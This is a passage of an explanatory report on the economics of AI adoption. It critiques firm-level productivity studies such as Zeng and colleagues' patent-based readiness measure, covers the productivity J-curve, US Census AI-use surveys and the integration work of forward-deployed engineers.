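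When AI saves time on one task, the firm may gain less overall because other tasks can take longer. Suppose writing code takes 30 per cent of a developer's week and reviewing colleagues' code takes 10 per cent. If AI halves the writing time, it saves 15 per cent of the week. If the extra code also doubles the reviewing time, the saving falls to 5 per cent. *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites a similar offset in records that the software company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 individual developers were still producing more with AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than output.

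## Whether the return to AI depends on the industry

Company accounts show more directly than benchmarks whether similar investments in AI bring different results in different fields. Zeng and colleagues found such differences among listed Chinese companies. AI was associated with lower productivity in fields whose inventors had hardly combined it with their own technology, and with roughly no change in the fields that had combined the two most. Studies of American and German companies find gains from AI in a wide range of industries, though American factories lost productivity at first. Zeng and colleagues did not run the same test on traditional IT, so their results can't show that AI depends on its industry more than earlier technology did.

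### Measuring readiness and capability

Zeng and colleagues followed more than 3,000 companies from 2016 to 2022. They built their measure of domain AI readiness from the codes that patent offices use to classify inventions. A drug patent, for example, may carry one code for medical preparations and another for a type of chemical compound, because the invention draws on both fields.

The researchers started from a Chinese government list of the patent codes that count as AI. For every other code, they counted how often it appeared on a patent alongside an AI code in a given year, then ranked the codes and divided them into ten equal groups. Codes in the top group score 1, those in the next group 0.9, and so on down to 0.1. A code that never appears with an AI code scores 0.

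A company's readiness is the average score of its patents. In the paper's example, a company has one patent in a field that scores 0.8, six in a field that scores 0.5 and three in a field that scores 0.6. Its readiness is (0.8 + 3.0 + 1.8)/10 = 0.56. Average readiness in the sample is 0.48.

The other main measure, AI capability, combines how often AI-related words appear in a company's annual report, the value of the AI-related equipment and software in its accounts, and the share of its job advertisements that list AI skills. Zeng and colleagues put the three on a common scale and add them up. They leave out AI patents, which would have linked the measure of capability to the measure of readiness.

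### The readiness at which AI starts to pay

With *C* for a company's AI capability and *R* for its readiness, the main regression is:

productivity next year = β₁*C* + β₂*R* + β₃(*C* × *R*) + other terms

The other terms control for the company's size, debt and stock-market valuation, for conditions in each year, and for each company's usual productivity. The regression therefore compares a company's productivity after its AI capability rose with its own average.

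The effect of one more unit of capability on productivity is β₁ + β₃*R*. If β₁ is negative and β₃ is positive, as Zeng and colleagues find, AI lowers productivity in fields with low readiness, and lowers it less or raises it in fields with higher readiness. The effect is zero at the break-even readiness, *R* = −β₁/β₃. The table gives their estimates for two measures of productivity, and the break-even points and effects at full readiness calculated from them.

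| Version | Measure of productivity | β₁ | β₃ | Break-even readiness | Effect at readiness 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All variation in readiness | Revenue per employee | −0.0297 | 0.0272 | 1.09 | −0.003 |
| All variation in readiness | Total factor productivity | −0.0299 | 0.0157 | 1.90 | −0.014 |
| Outside advances only | Revenue per employee | −0.0774 | 0.0822 | 0.94 | +0.005 |
| Outside advances only | Total factor productivity | −0.0572 | 0.0480 | 1.19 | −0.009 |
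| Outside advances, with regional policies as instrument | Revenue per employee | −1.1668 | 1.0436 | 1.12 | −0.123 |
| Outside advances, with regional policies as instrument | Total factor productivity | −1.1839 | 1.1070 | 1.07 | −0.077 |

In five of the six rows, the break-even point for AI is above 1. Readiness can't exceed 1, so no company in the sample reached the break-even point in those rows. In the remaining row it is 0.94, which a company could reach only if nearly all its patents were in the highest-scoring fields.

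Zeng and colleagues conclude that AI has a positive overall effect in fields of high readiness, but their estimates don't support this for productivity. The effects at full readiness are small compared with their uncertainty, so the readiest fields could see either a modest gain or a modest loss. The finding that losses are smaller in more ready fields is better supported.

In the first row of the table, a company whose AI capability is one standard deviation higher has about 1.9 per cent less revenue per employee at a readiness of 0, 1.0 per cent less at average readiness and 0.2 per cent less at a readiness of 1.

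The results for new products are more favourable. Zeng and colleagues measured new products by the trademarks that companies applied for the following year, because Chinese companies commonly register a trademark before they launch a product. One standard deviation more AI capability goes with about 17 per cent more trademarks at a readiness of 1, but hardly any more at a readiness of 0. If AI helps companies in ready fields, the benefit seems to appear in new products before it appears in productivity.

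### Advances in a field and changes of field

A company's readiness can rise because its field advances or because the company moves to another field. If the company in the example keeps the same patents while the score of its main field rises from 0.5 to 0.7, its readiness rises from 0.56 to 0.68. If the scores stay the same but the company replaces three of its six patents in that field with patents in the field that scores 0.8, its readiness rises from 0.56 to 0.65.

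Zeng and colleagues calculated readiness twice more to separate outside advances from a company's own moves between fields. For outside advances, they fixed each company's mix of patents at its mix over the whole period and let the fields' scores change. For the company's own moves, they fixed the scores and let the mix change. β₃ for revenue per employee was 0.082 with outside advances, about three times the original estimate, and 0.020 with the company's own moves, too small to rule out chance. They conclude that a company gains from AI when its field becomes ready, and gains little by changing fields to get closer to AI.

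The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is weak. The estimate for companies' own moves is so imprecise that the true figure could be as high as 0.07, not far from the estimate for outside advances. Failing to detect an effect doesn't show that there is none, and the two estimates are not clearly different.

The first half also has a problem. Zeng and colleagues note that readiness changes little within a company over seven years, so the regression mostly compares how companies in ready and unready fields did after investing in AI. That comparison suits the claim that the return to AI depends on the domain. It is weaker evidence that the return in a given field rises as the field advances, which a company would need to know before taking the paper's advice to wait.

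Zeng and colleagues find that universities and other research institutions do some of the early work of combining AI with particular fields. These institutions file 22 per cent of Chinese AI patents, and companies file 71 per cent. When the institutions patent a combination of AI and a field, companies tend to file more patents of that kind over the next two years. Patents by individual inventors have no such relationship with later company patents, so a general rise in AI patenting is a less likely explanation.

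### Regional policies as an instrument

Companies choose how much to invest in AI, and the choice may depend on things that also affect their productivity, such as a new chief executive. Economists deal with this by looking for an instrument, something that affects the outcome only by changing the investment. Zeng and colleagues used 1,343 Chinese policies that mention AI, many of which offer companies subsidies or tax reductions. They used the number of policies in force in each province to predict the AI capability of companies there a year later.

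The instrumented estimates are roughly 10 to 20 times the ordinary ones, and Zeng and colleagues infer that the ordinary estimates understate the true effects. But if the instrumented estimates were right, a company of average readiness would lose about a third of its revenue per employee when its AI capability rose by one standard deviation. That seems implausible, because Chinese companies would surely have noticed such a large loss.

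The method itself can produce such figures. In its simplest form, it divides the policies' effect on productivity by their effect on AI capability, which is only about 0.02 here. Suppose provinces with more AI policies also improved their roads, and the roads raised productivity by 1 per cent for each unit of the policy measure. That gain would be counted as an effect of AI and would add 0.01/0.02 = 0.5 to the estimate, which is more than any ordinary estimate in the table. A weak instrument, one that barely changes the investment, magnifies small flaws in this way. The usual measure of an instrument's strength is about 8 in this study, and economists generally want at least 10.

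Zeng and colleagues tested whether the policies raised productivity in ways other than through AI by looking at companies with no AI staff and no AI assets. If they did, these companies should have benefited too, particularly in ready fields. They show no clear gain in revenue per employee or total factor productivity. But there are far fewer of them, and for total factor productivity the data can't exclude a gain as large as the one at companies that invested in AI.

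It is also possible that the instrumented estimates are correct for an unusual group. They describe companies that invested in AI only because of a policy, and those companies may have had the least use for it.

### What the two measures may be picking up

A field's readiness for AI may partly reflect AI's past success there. Suppose AI works well in machine tools because a factory can measure at once whether a part has come out right. Companies would make money from AI there and also file patents that combine AI with machine tools, which would raise the field's readiness. Readiness would then go with high returns, but ease of measurement would have caused both. In Zeng and colleagues' data, one class of machine-tool patents did rise from the second-lowest readiness group to the highest between 2016 and 2022.

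If patents only follow success, an industry's readiness would still be a useful sign for a company deciding whether to invest. But in that case, a government would not make AI more profitable in steelmaking by paying for more patents.

Zeng and colleagues' results held when they dropped every company that had filed an AI patent, and when they ranked fields by the share of patents that involve AI instead of the number. Scoring by group also stops one very active company from making its whole field look ready. These steps reduce the influence of a company's own patents on its score, but an entire field could still score highly because AI had already benefited companies there. Patents are also a poor guide to fields such as hotels and retailing, where companies can use AI heavily without inventing much they can patent.

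Another problem is that the measure of AI capability includes some traditional IT. The words used to identify AI assets include "server", "computer", "software", "network" and "website", and by that count the typical company in the sample has about 200 million yuan of AI assets. The words counted as AI in annual reports include "mobile payment" and "digital marketing". A retail chain that bought new tills and built a website would therefore score higher on AI capability.

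This makes the contrast with traditional IT especially hard to draw from the study. A suitable test would put AI and IT in the same regression with separate measures, *C* for AI and *T* for IT:

productivity next year = β₁*C* + β₂*R* + β₃(*C* × *R*) + β₄*T* + β₅(*T* × *R*) + other terms

If the return to AI depends on the domain more than the return to IT does, β₃ should be clearly larger than β₅, but Zeng and colleagues don't estimate β₅. The earlier research behind their contrast between AI and IT compared regions, so it can't show that differences between industries were small. For hospitals that installed electronic records, the domain and the region seem to have mattered together.

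Readiness, as measured by patents, may also matter less now that general language models supply much of a field's public knowledge. If these models have weakened domain dependence, β₃ should be smaller in data from 2023 onwards, at least for work that is mostly reading and writing.

### Returns in other countries and industries

Other researchers have measured the return to AI in different countries and with different definitions of AI:

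- Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, used online CVs to find the share of workers with AI skills at listed American companies, and compared its growth from 2010 to 2018 with the companies' growth.
- Czarnitzki, Fernández and Rammer (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and firm-level productivity*, used a government-style innovation survey of 5,851 German firms, of which 409 used AI in 2018.
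- Acharya, Shao and Xu, in *AI and Productivity*, used records of when 2,600 listed American companies first installed an AI product, such as Google's machine-learning software TensorFlow. Their data run from 2011 to 2021 and leave out financial companies.
- McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, worked with the US Census Bureau on surveys of manufacturers for 2017 and 2021.

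| Study | Growth and invention | Productivity | Which companies did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babina and colleagues | Sales 19.5% higher for each standard deviation of AI investment | No clear change | Larger ones; gains in manufacturing, finance and retail alike |
| Czarnitzki and colleagues | Not the main subject | Sales about 5.5% higher for the same inputs | Not compared across industries |
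| Acharya and colleagues | 19% more patents after three years | Total factor productivity about 8.9% higher | Those in a single line of business; no clear advantage for high-tech companies |
| McElheran and colleagues | Faster growth later among early users | Total factor productivity 1.33% lower at first for each standard deviation of AI use | Younger ones |

The results of Babina and colleagues look like the strongest evidence that the return to AI does not depend on the industry, because AI was associated with growth in every major sector. The gains came through new products, as the trademark results in China also suggest. Employment rose by 18.1 per cent, almost as much as sales. Sales per worker therefore rose by only about 1 per cent, so the companies grew without becoming noticeably more productive.

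The return to AI could still depend on the domain even if every sector gains. Companies invest where they expect to profit, so a study of those that invested heavily may find gains in retailing even if AI would have been useless to most retailers. Manufacturing also includes fields as different as chip-making and cement, whose gains may differ. A test of Zeng and colleagues' claim would have to compare the size of the gain across narrower fields, including those where few companies have tried AI.

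Babina and colleagues' results barely changed when they accounted for companies' investment in robots, other data analysis and ordinary IT, so the growth is less likely to have come from computers in general. Their check doesn't show whether the return to ordinary IT varied less between industries than the return to AI did. Tambe's comparison of AI with databases and networks doesn't show this either, because it removes differences between industries.

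Acharya and colleagues tested directly whether high-tech companies gained more from AI and found little sign of it. The effects on patenting also remained when they left high-tech companies out. But they defined high-tech narrowly, as information companies and professional, scientific and technical services. A maker of computer chips or drugs therefore doesn't count as high-tech, though it might be in one of the most ready fields by Zeng and colleagues' measure.

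Their comparison of focused and diversified companies is closer to the idea of a domain. On several measures of patenting, AI helped companies with a single line of business more than diversified ones. The researchers had expected the opposite, because diversified companies have more varied data to learn from. One explanation they offer is that focused companies have more consistent data and deeper expertise, which fits the claim that AI needs both from its domain. But focused companies also have fewer divisions competing for money and attention, which would have helped them with any new technology.

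The 8.9 per cent gain in productivity is the difference between companies that adopted AI and companies that didn't. Productivity fell over the same period at the companies that didn't, perhaps because they lost business to the others, so part of the gap may be a transfer between competitors.

*AI-Absorbing Innovation* (Morse and Nain, 2026) offers another kind of evidence that AI is more valuable when combined with other knowledge. The study examined American patents outside information technology that cite an earlier AI patent, such as one for a surgical device that uses methods from face recognition. Judging by stock-market reactions, these patents were worth about 0.4 per cent more than comparable patents that didn't cite AI. Patents within information technology gained nothing from citing AI. Companies with more of these combined inventions grew faster, again without a clear rise in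 productivity. Because the study only separates IT from everything else, it can't show whether the combination was worth more in surgery than in farming.

Morse and Nain also found a correlation of only about 0.09 between their measure and the one that Babina and colleagues built from CVs, so the companies that hire people with AI skills are mostly not the ones that build AI into their patents. Company studies probably disagree partly because they use "AI" to mean different things.

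### Why the size of the effect is so uncertain

The German and American studies have the same problem with instruments as the Chinese one. Without instruments, Czarnitzki and colleagues estimate that firms using AI sell 5.5 to 5.7 per cent more with the same inputs. Their first instrumented estimates imply that AI more than triples sales, which they find hard to believe. When they give more weight to firms that resemble the AI users, the estimated gain falls to roughly 30 to 40 per cent. When they look only at changes between 2017 and 2018, it is between 1 and 6 per cent.

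McElheran and colleagues' estimate moves just as far in the opposite direction when they use an instrument, from a loss of 1.33 per cent to a loss of about 44 per cent. They think the larger figure applies only to plants whose decision to use AI depended on whether they had staff with the right skills, and not to digitally advanced businesses that would have used it anyway. One instrumented estimate therefore implies that AI triples a firm's sales, while another implies that it nearly halves a plant's productivity. The ordinary estimates, which range from a loss of about 1 per cent to a gain of about 9 per cent, are a better guide to the likely size of the effect, even though they can't fully separate cause from selection.

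The German study's instrument also conflicts with Zeng and colleagues' theory. Czarnitzki and colleagues predict a firm's use of AI partly from how many other firms in its industry had introduced it. This works only if other firms' use of AI affects the firm's productivity solely by leading it to use AI too. But Zeng and colleagues argue that a firm gets more out of its own AI when the rest of its field has already adapted the technology. If they are right, the German estimate attributes to each firm some of what its whole industry has achieved.

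Czarnitzki and colleagues' ordinary estimates don't have this problem, but they can't test the theory because they compare firms within 17 broad industries and give a single return for all of them.

### The productivity J-curve

The losses in China and in American factories may be temporary. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson proposed in 2021 that a new general-purpose technology first lowers measured productivity and later raises it, in a J-shaped curve. Syverson explained the mechanism in August 2026 for the Economic Innovation Group, an American research organisation. As David did for computers, he points to retraining and reorganisation, which accountants record as a cost rather than an investment, although the results last for years.

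In the following invented example, a company uses 100 units of labour and equipment each year. In years 2 and 3 it assigns a tenth of them to redesigning its work around AI. The new procedures come into use in year 4.

| Year | Recorded output | Unrecorded investment | Recorded inputs | Unrecorded input from new procedures | Measured productivity | Full productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
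| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 100 | 0 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 90 | 10 | 100 | 0 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 105 | 0 | 100 | 5 | 1.05 | 1.00 |

Measured productivity falls by 10 per cent, because the accounts leave out the new procedures that the company is building. It then rises above its original level, because the accounts leave out what those procedures contribute. Full productivity, which counts both, stays the same. If AI also made the company better at its work, full productivity would rise too, but measured productivity would still fall first.

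McElheran and colleagues argue that the dip in American factories was partly a real loss of output, not only a failure to record investment. Plants that used more AI showed signs of disruption, holding more half-finished goods, buying more industrial robots and cutting jobs. Older plants lost the most. About half of their loss was associated with dropping management practices that had served them well, such as setting clear targets and regularly reviewing performance.

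These losses varied widely within a single sector. Among younger plants, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with about 2 per cent more growth in labour productivity from 2017 to 2021. Firms that were trying to reach new markets or create new products also fared better. The return to AI in manufacturing therefore seems to depend in large part on a firm's age, strategy and management, as it did for computers in the 1990s.

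Measuring each plant separately can also miss gains elsewhere in the company. McElheran and colleagues estimate that plants that didn't use AI were about 40 per cent more productive per worker if their company used it at other plants. This estimate also relies on an instrumental variable, so its size is doubtful, but a company could plausibly apply what it learns at one plant to others.

Brynjolfsson and Syverson, who described the productivity J-curve with Rock, disagree about how far along it the economy is. In February 2026 Brynjolfsson said that companies had entered a "harvest phase" after a year of much faster productivity growth in the United States (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). Six months later Syverson wrote that it was too early to know. He found that American sectors that used AI more had seen a larger improvement in their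 contribution to productivity growth since 2019, but the pattern was weak enough that it could be due to chance. Much of the weakness came from retailing, which improved a great deal while using little AI. Without retailing the relationship was more than twice as strong, though Syverson warns against dropping a sector because it doesn't fit. His earlier work with Brynjolfsson and Rock found that measured productivity can be too low for more than a decade after a new technology arrives.

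### Unready fields or late starters

The J-curve offers another explanation for the Chinese results. Suppose that in every industry AI lowers measured productivity by 10 per cent for two years and then raises it to 5 per cent above its original level. If electronics companies start using AI in 2018 and food companies in 2021, a researcher looking at 2022 would find a gain of 5 per cent in electronics and a loss of 10 per cent in food. Electronics companies would also have filed more AI patents, so their field would score higher for readiness. The researcher would conclude that AI raises productivity only in ready fields, although food companies would have the same gain by 2023.

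Zeng and colleagues' data allow a rough check, because they separated companies that were hiring AI staff in 2016 or 2017 from the rest. The early group had four or five years to recover from any dip, but at the sample's average readiness the two groups' results were nearly the same. One more unit of AI capability was associated with about 2.4 per cent less revenue per employee in the early group and 2.8 per cent less in the later group. Readiness made a clear difference only in the later group, where the break-even point was 0.75. Zeng and colleagues take this to mean that the early companies invested before their fields were ready.

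The check is some evidence against a short J-curve, but the early group is small, its estimates are imprecise, and the later group includes companies that never hired AI staff. In the United States, Babina and colleagues found that growth began two to three years after companies invested in AI, and Acharya and colleagues found that patenting rose within one to two years. If Chinese companies had followed the same timetable, the early group should have been ahead by 2022. Data that cover more years and include each company's first year of using AI would show whether companies in unready fields catch up.

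## Where firms use AI and what it takes to install

About a quarter of American businesses used AI in the autumn of 2026, mostly for a few office tasks such as writing and marketing. Information and finance companies use it far more than shops do, but most firms in any industry have changed little about how they work. Bringing AI into a firm's main operations still takes skilled people who learn that firm's systems and rules, and in 2026 the companies that sell the models began sending their own engineers to do this work. National productivity figures show little effect so far.

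### Which firms use AI

The US Census Bureau publishes results every two weeks from its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which covers about 1.2 million businesses in rotation. Until November 2025, the survey asked whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". It now asks about use "in any of its business functions", so it also counts simple tasks such as drafting emails. The table gives figures from the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), for answers collected up to 3 May 2026.

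| Sector | Used AI in the past two weeks | Expected to use it within six months |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 39.7% | about 42% |
| Finance and insurance | 33.9% | about 39% |
| All businesses | 19.8% | 20–23% |
| Retail trade | about 14% | about 17% |

Retailers did not expect to catch up soon, and businesses' forecasts of their own AI use have lately been accurate. In late 2025 more than 20 per cent of businesses expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 per cent were using it in the second quarter of 2026, according to a US Bureau of Economic Analysis comparison summarised by TechInformed.

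Use has kept rising since then, reaching 24.6 per cent in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a copy of the Census Bureau's series by the consultancy Kent Applied. Later that month, because of an executive order, the bureau began asking about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The next two results were 24.2 and 25.0 per cent, so the new name seems to have made little difference.

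AI use varies widely within broad sectors. The rate in health care and social assistance was 27.6 per cent in early October, slightly above the national rate, but nursing and residential care facilities used AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient services.

Large firms are the most likely to use AI, though very small firms are slightly more likely to use it than slightly larger ones. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison averaged six surveys to 4 October and found that 40.7 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21.1 per cent of those with five to nine and 23.3 per cent of those with one to four.

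The measured gap in AI use between industries depends heavily on the survey question. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026), a Federal Reserve Board note, compares the last results under the old wording, which covered AI use in producing goods or services, with the first under the new wording, which covered any use. Reported use rose by 10.6 percentage points (47 per cent) in professional services and by 7.5 points (159 per cent) in manufacturing, which implies increases from about 23 to 33 per cent of professional firms and from about 5 to 12 per cent of manufacturers. Professional firms were therefore almost five times as likely as manufacturers to use AI in producing goods or services, but less than three times as likely to use it for any purpose. Some of the rise may reflect real growth in the few weeks between the two sets of results, but the gap between industries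 still appears to be wider in a firm's main work than in its office work, roughly as Zeng and colleagues would predict.

Only about 10 per cent of the businesses surveyed replied in the months when the bureau asked its most detailed questions about AI, but that was still about 117,000 responses. About one in ten respondents did not know whether their business used AI.

### The missing comparison with computers

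Fruits and Stout (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, report that nearly 40 per cent of American adults under 65 were using generative AI by late 2024, and that it had spread faster than personal computers or the internet did at comparable stages. This comparison measures use by individuals, so it cannot show whether AI has spread less evenly among industries than computers did.

Official records from the computer era don't fill the gap. *Measuring Artificial Intelligence Use by Businesses* (Dinlersoz, Foster and colleagues, 2025) describes the Census Bureau's older technology surveys, which went only to factories. Dedicated surveys in 1988, 1991 and 1993 covered advanced manufacturing equipment, and a 1999 supplement covered computer networks. The bureau has recorded firms' capital spending across the economy since 1993, but spending on equipment is a poor guide to how many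 firms in each industry used it.

A fair comparison would also have to match technologies by how hard they are to install. Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein found in 2000 that email and company-wide internet software spread differently. A chatbot that drafts letters is closer to email, and a model that settles insurance claims is closer to company-wide software, but the Census question counts both as AI.

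### Why the surveys disagree

Other surveys put the use of AI much higher than the Census Bureau does, partly because they count different things.

| Source | Date | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | December 2025 | Firms that use AI | 18% |
| Census Bureau | November 2025 to January 2026 | The same, weighted by number of employees | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | November 2025 | Workers who use generative AI at work | 41% |
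| Survey of Business Uncertainty | November 2025 | Firms that use AI, weighted by number of employees | 78% |
| Ramp | September 2026 | Businesses in the payment company's sample that paid for AI that month | 55.9% |

Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 per cent of American firms but provide 56.2 per cent of jobs, so weighting by employees changes the measured rate of AI use. Allen suggests that this, together with large firms' heavier use of AI, explains a considerable share of the gap between 18 and 78 per cent. But weighting the Census Bureau's own figure by employees raises it only to 32 per cent, which accounts for 14 of the 60 percentage points.

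The rest must have other causes. Allen notes that the senior executives who answer the Survey of Business Uncertainty may feel pressure to report AI use as evidence of efficiency. People who fill in the Census form may assume it refers to substantial use, because the bureau originally designed its questions that way.

The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) presents Ramp's figure as the share of "all businesses" that pay for AI, but the sample is drawn from Ramp's own customers. In *AI adoption in 2026*, the investor Nathan Benaich points out that payment records miss free tools and include subscriptions that staff rarely open. McKinsey's 2026 survey, in which nearly nine in ten respondents reported regular use, again leaned towards large organisations. Benaich reports that 36 per cent of its 1,719 respondents worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion.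 The Census series is the better guide to how many businesses use AI, and the survey of workers to how many people do.

### Using AI and using it intensively

A firm counts as an AI user if one employee asked a chatbot a question in the past two weeks. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper published in November, that adoption is growing rapidly but that most firms are "not using AI very intensively or at all". Economists told Kevin Warsh of the Federal Reserve the same thing that month, calling AI use "wide but shallow", according to Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026).

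In November 2025, 41 per cent of American workers used generative AI for work, but only 12 per cent had used it every day in the previous week. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than two-thirds of them regularly used AI, for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

Using AI for 1.5 hours a week limits how much time it could have saved these executives. If the work done in those hours would have taken twice as long without AI, an executive who works 40 hours a week would save 1.5 hours, or just under 4 per cent of the week. If AI made the work only a third faster, the saving would be half an hour, or a little over 1 per cent.

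Using answers to the Census Bureau's detailed questions, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that 57 per cent of firms that used AI did so in three or fewer business functions. The most common functions were sales and marketing (52 per cent), strategy and business development (45 per cent) and IT (41 per cent), and the least common were production, distribution and sourcing. Among firms whose employees used generative AI, 85 per cent reported using it for writing or editing.

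Nearly every industry has marketing, planning and IT, and a general language model can help with these in a steelworks much as it does in a bank. Production and sourcing differ far more between industries. The pattern of use therefore suggests that language models have spread first through work that needs little knowledge of the industry. Differences in reported AI use between sectors also partly reflect how much paperwork each has. An industry with many desk workers will report more use than construction, even if the models handle both industries' paperwork equally well.

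AI use also varies between individual workers. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, found that generative AI was used across many occupations and tasks, but that in most of them fewer than half of workers used it. A task's theoretical exposure to AI explained only part of the variation in who used it. Two accountants doing very similar work may differ in whether they use AI at all, and industry data cannot explain the difference.

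### Reasons for staying out

The Census Bureau asks firms that don't plan to use AI in the next six months why not. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* gives the results for one state, whose overall rates are very close to the national ones. The most common reason was that AI was "not applicable" to the business, followed by lack of knowledge about what AI can do. In a separate summary from the department, about 63 per cent of these firms said AI was not applicable. Roughly 22 per cent cited lack of knowledge, and about the same share cited worries about privacy or security. About 7 per cent cited cost, and about 6 per cent cited a shortage of skilled workers.

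Since 56 per cent of the state's businesses had no plans to use AI, roughly a third of all businesses there consider it irrelevant. AI may have little to offer them, as the claim about domains would suggest, or their owners may never have looked into it. A roofing firm that rules out AI might be right about laying tiles but wrong about estimates and invoices.

Cost and skills may rank low because most of these firms never got far enough with AI to run into problems with either. A firm discovers that its records are in the wrong format only when it tries to connect a model to them. The firms' answers are therefore weak evidence that adaptation is cheap.

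Most firms using AI in North Carolina had made no operational changes to support it. Those that had were usually developing new workflows or training staff. Nationally, 16.1 per cent of firms using AI said it had replaced existing software or equipment, and 10.1 per cent said it had replaced a task that employees used to do.

### Why failure rates are unreliable

Business articles often claim that a very large share of corporate AI projects fail. These figures are hard to interpret because "failure" can mean that a firm cancelled a project, that a trial never reached daily use, or that the firm found no benefit in its accounts.

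Suppose a firm starts 100 small trials. It stops 60 early because they don't look promising and puts the other 40 into use. Of those 40, 25 save time, and 5 of the 25 save enough for the finance department to notice. The failure rate is 60, 75 or 95 per cent, depending on which of these outcomes counts as success. Even the 95 per cent rate would be consistent with a sensible policy of trying many cheap ideas and keeping the good ones.

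Real surveys can also be misread as measuring how often AI projects fail. Benaich reports that 37 per cent of McKinsey's respondents attributed some positive effect on operating profit to AI, which could be misreported as a 63 per cent failure rate. Nine in ten executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey reported no effect on employment or productivity over three years, which could be misreported as a 90 per cent failure rate. But neither survey asked about individual projects, and executives who use AI for 1.5 hours a week would not expect a large effect. A useful failure rate would need a representative sample of projects, a fixed definition of success, and the failure rate of ordinary software projects for comparison.

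The Census question about reasons for not using AI groups firms that abandoned it with firms that never tried it, so the answers do not show why firms abandon AI. Firms abandon other technologies too. Dinlersoz and colleagues recall that the bureau added a question about self-checkout tills to its 2017 economic census because it expected nearly every supermarket to install them, but some chains later removed them.

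### Engineers inside the customer's firm

In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, another Federal Reserve note, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) distinguish the cost of running a model from the fixed cost of integrating it into a firm's own systems. The running cost is fairly easy to observe, but nobody observes the integration cost directly. A firm can pay little for a model that completes an isolated task, but replacing a complete workflow often requires expensive integration.

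In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft all moved to supply some of that work themselves by placing their own engineers inside customers' firms. The industry calls these people forward-deployed engineers, a job title that the data-analysis company Palantir made familiar. Consider an insurer that wants a general language model to settle small claims for water damage. The engineer's work would go roughly like this:

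1. Sit with the claims staff, see how they settle a claim, and write down the exceptions that no manual mentions, such as the builders whose estimates always need a second look.
2. Obtain permission to use the policy, payment and customer records, and connect the model to them through retrieval and software tools.
3. Collect several hundred past claims and have experienced staff agree on the correct decision for each one.
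4. Run the model on those claims, find out why it gets some wrong, and change the instructions, documents or connections until the results are good enough.
5. Let the model propose decisions on live claims while a person approves each one.
6. Agree which claims the model may settle alone, who is responsible for its mistakes, and what records an auditor will need.
7. Train the staff, hand the system over, and repeat the tests whenever the model or the insurer's rules change.

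Little of the installation work involves changing the model's weights. Most of it is learning how one firm makes decisions, which is the private context that raised scores most in the tests by Sriram and colleagues. The engineers also bring what they learn from working beside users back to their employer. This reduces the guesswork described in Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, where the producer of a technology must guess what its users will invent.

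### A lasting cost or an early stage

This hiring may mean that adaptation has become the main cost of AI. Models are getting cheaper and any rival can rent the same one, so the labour that fits a model to a customer is the scarce input. Companies that sell access to models would rather sell access alone, because software, unlike engineers, can serve another customer at almost no cost. That they do this work anyway suggests that many customers could not manage it without them.

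Alternatively, the engineers may be building tools that will make most of their work unnecessary. Once one team has connected a model to a common claims system, other insurers that use that system can reuse the connection. Much of the work is also programming, and models are quickly getting better at it. Soto and colleagues report that, as of mid-2026, the length of the software tasks that models could complete was doubling every several months.

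The time that reusable software can save depends on how a project's hours are split among tasks. Suppose a project takes 1,000 hours: 400 to connect systems, 200 to learn the firm's procedures, 250 to build and run the tests, and 150 for the supervised trial. If reusable software cuts the time spent connecting systems by 90 per cent, the project still takes 640 hours. Even if connecting systems took no time, 600 hours would remain. The total would fall much further only if models also learned procedures from the firm's records and built their own tests, and the firm trusted the results.

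The consultants who installed enterprise software in the 1990s had a similar job. They interviewed each department, chose settings, moved old records into the new format, rewrote procedures and trained staff. Over time, suppliers built more of what they learned into standard versions for particular industries, but the consultants did not disappear. Tessera Labs, whose projects supplied the tasks for Sriram and colleagues' tests, still does this kind of work.

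That history suggests that reusable tools will make each project cheaper, but large firms will still need specialists. Small firms may benefit more, as they did when ready-made accounting packages let them avoid hiring programmers. Checking the finished work still takes longer with a model, because a model that settles one claim correctly or raises one correct sepsis alarm may get the next one wrong.

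The ratio of deployed engineers to business customers at model companies over the next few years would help decide between the two interpretations. If a company's customers increase tenfold while its engineers only double, it is reusing work from one customer to the next. If both grow at the same rate, it is mainly selling consulting along with its model.

### Frey's bottleneck

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey expects modest gains from AI mainly because its work is hard to check. In *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), he argues that computers and the internet sped up calculation and the search for information, and that people could just use the faster method. A spreadsheet could pass on a bad input, "but it did not invent arithmetic". AI produces finished work, such as an essay or a program, which can be wrong in ways that look right. It therefore has to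 be checked by someone with the knowledge that AI was supposed to replace.

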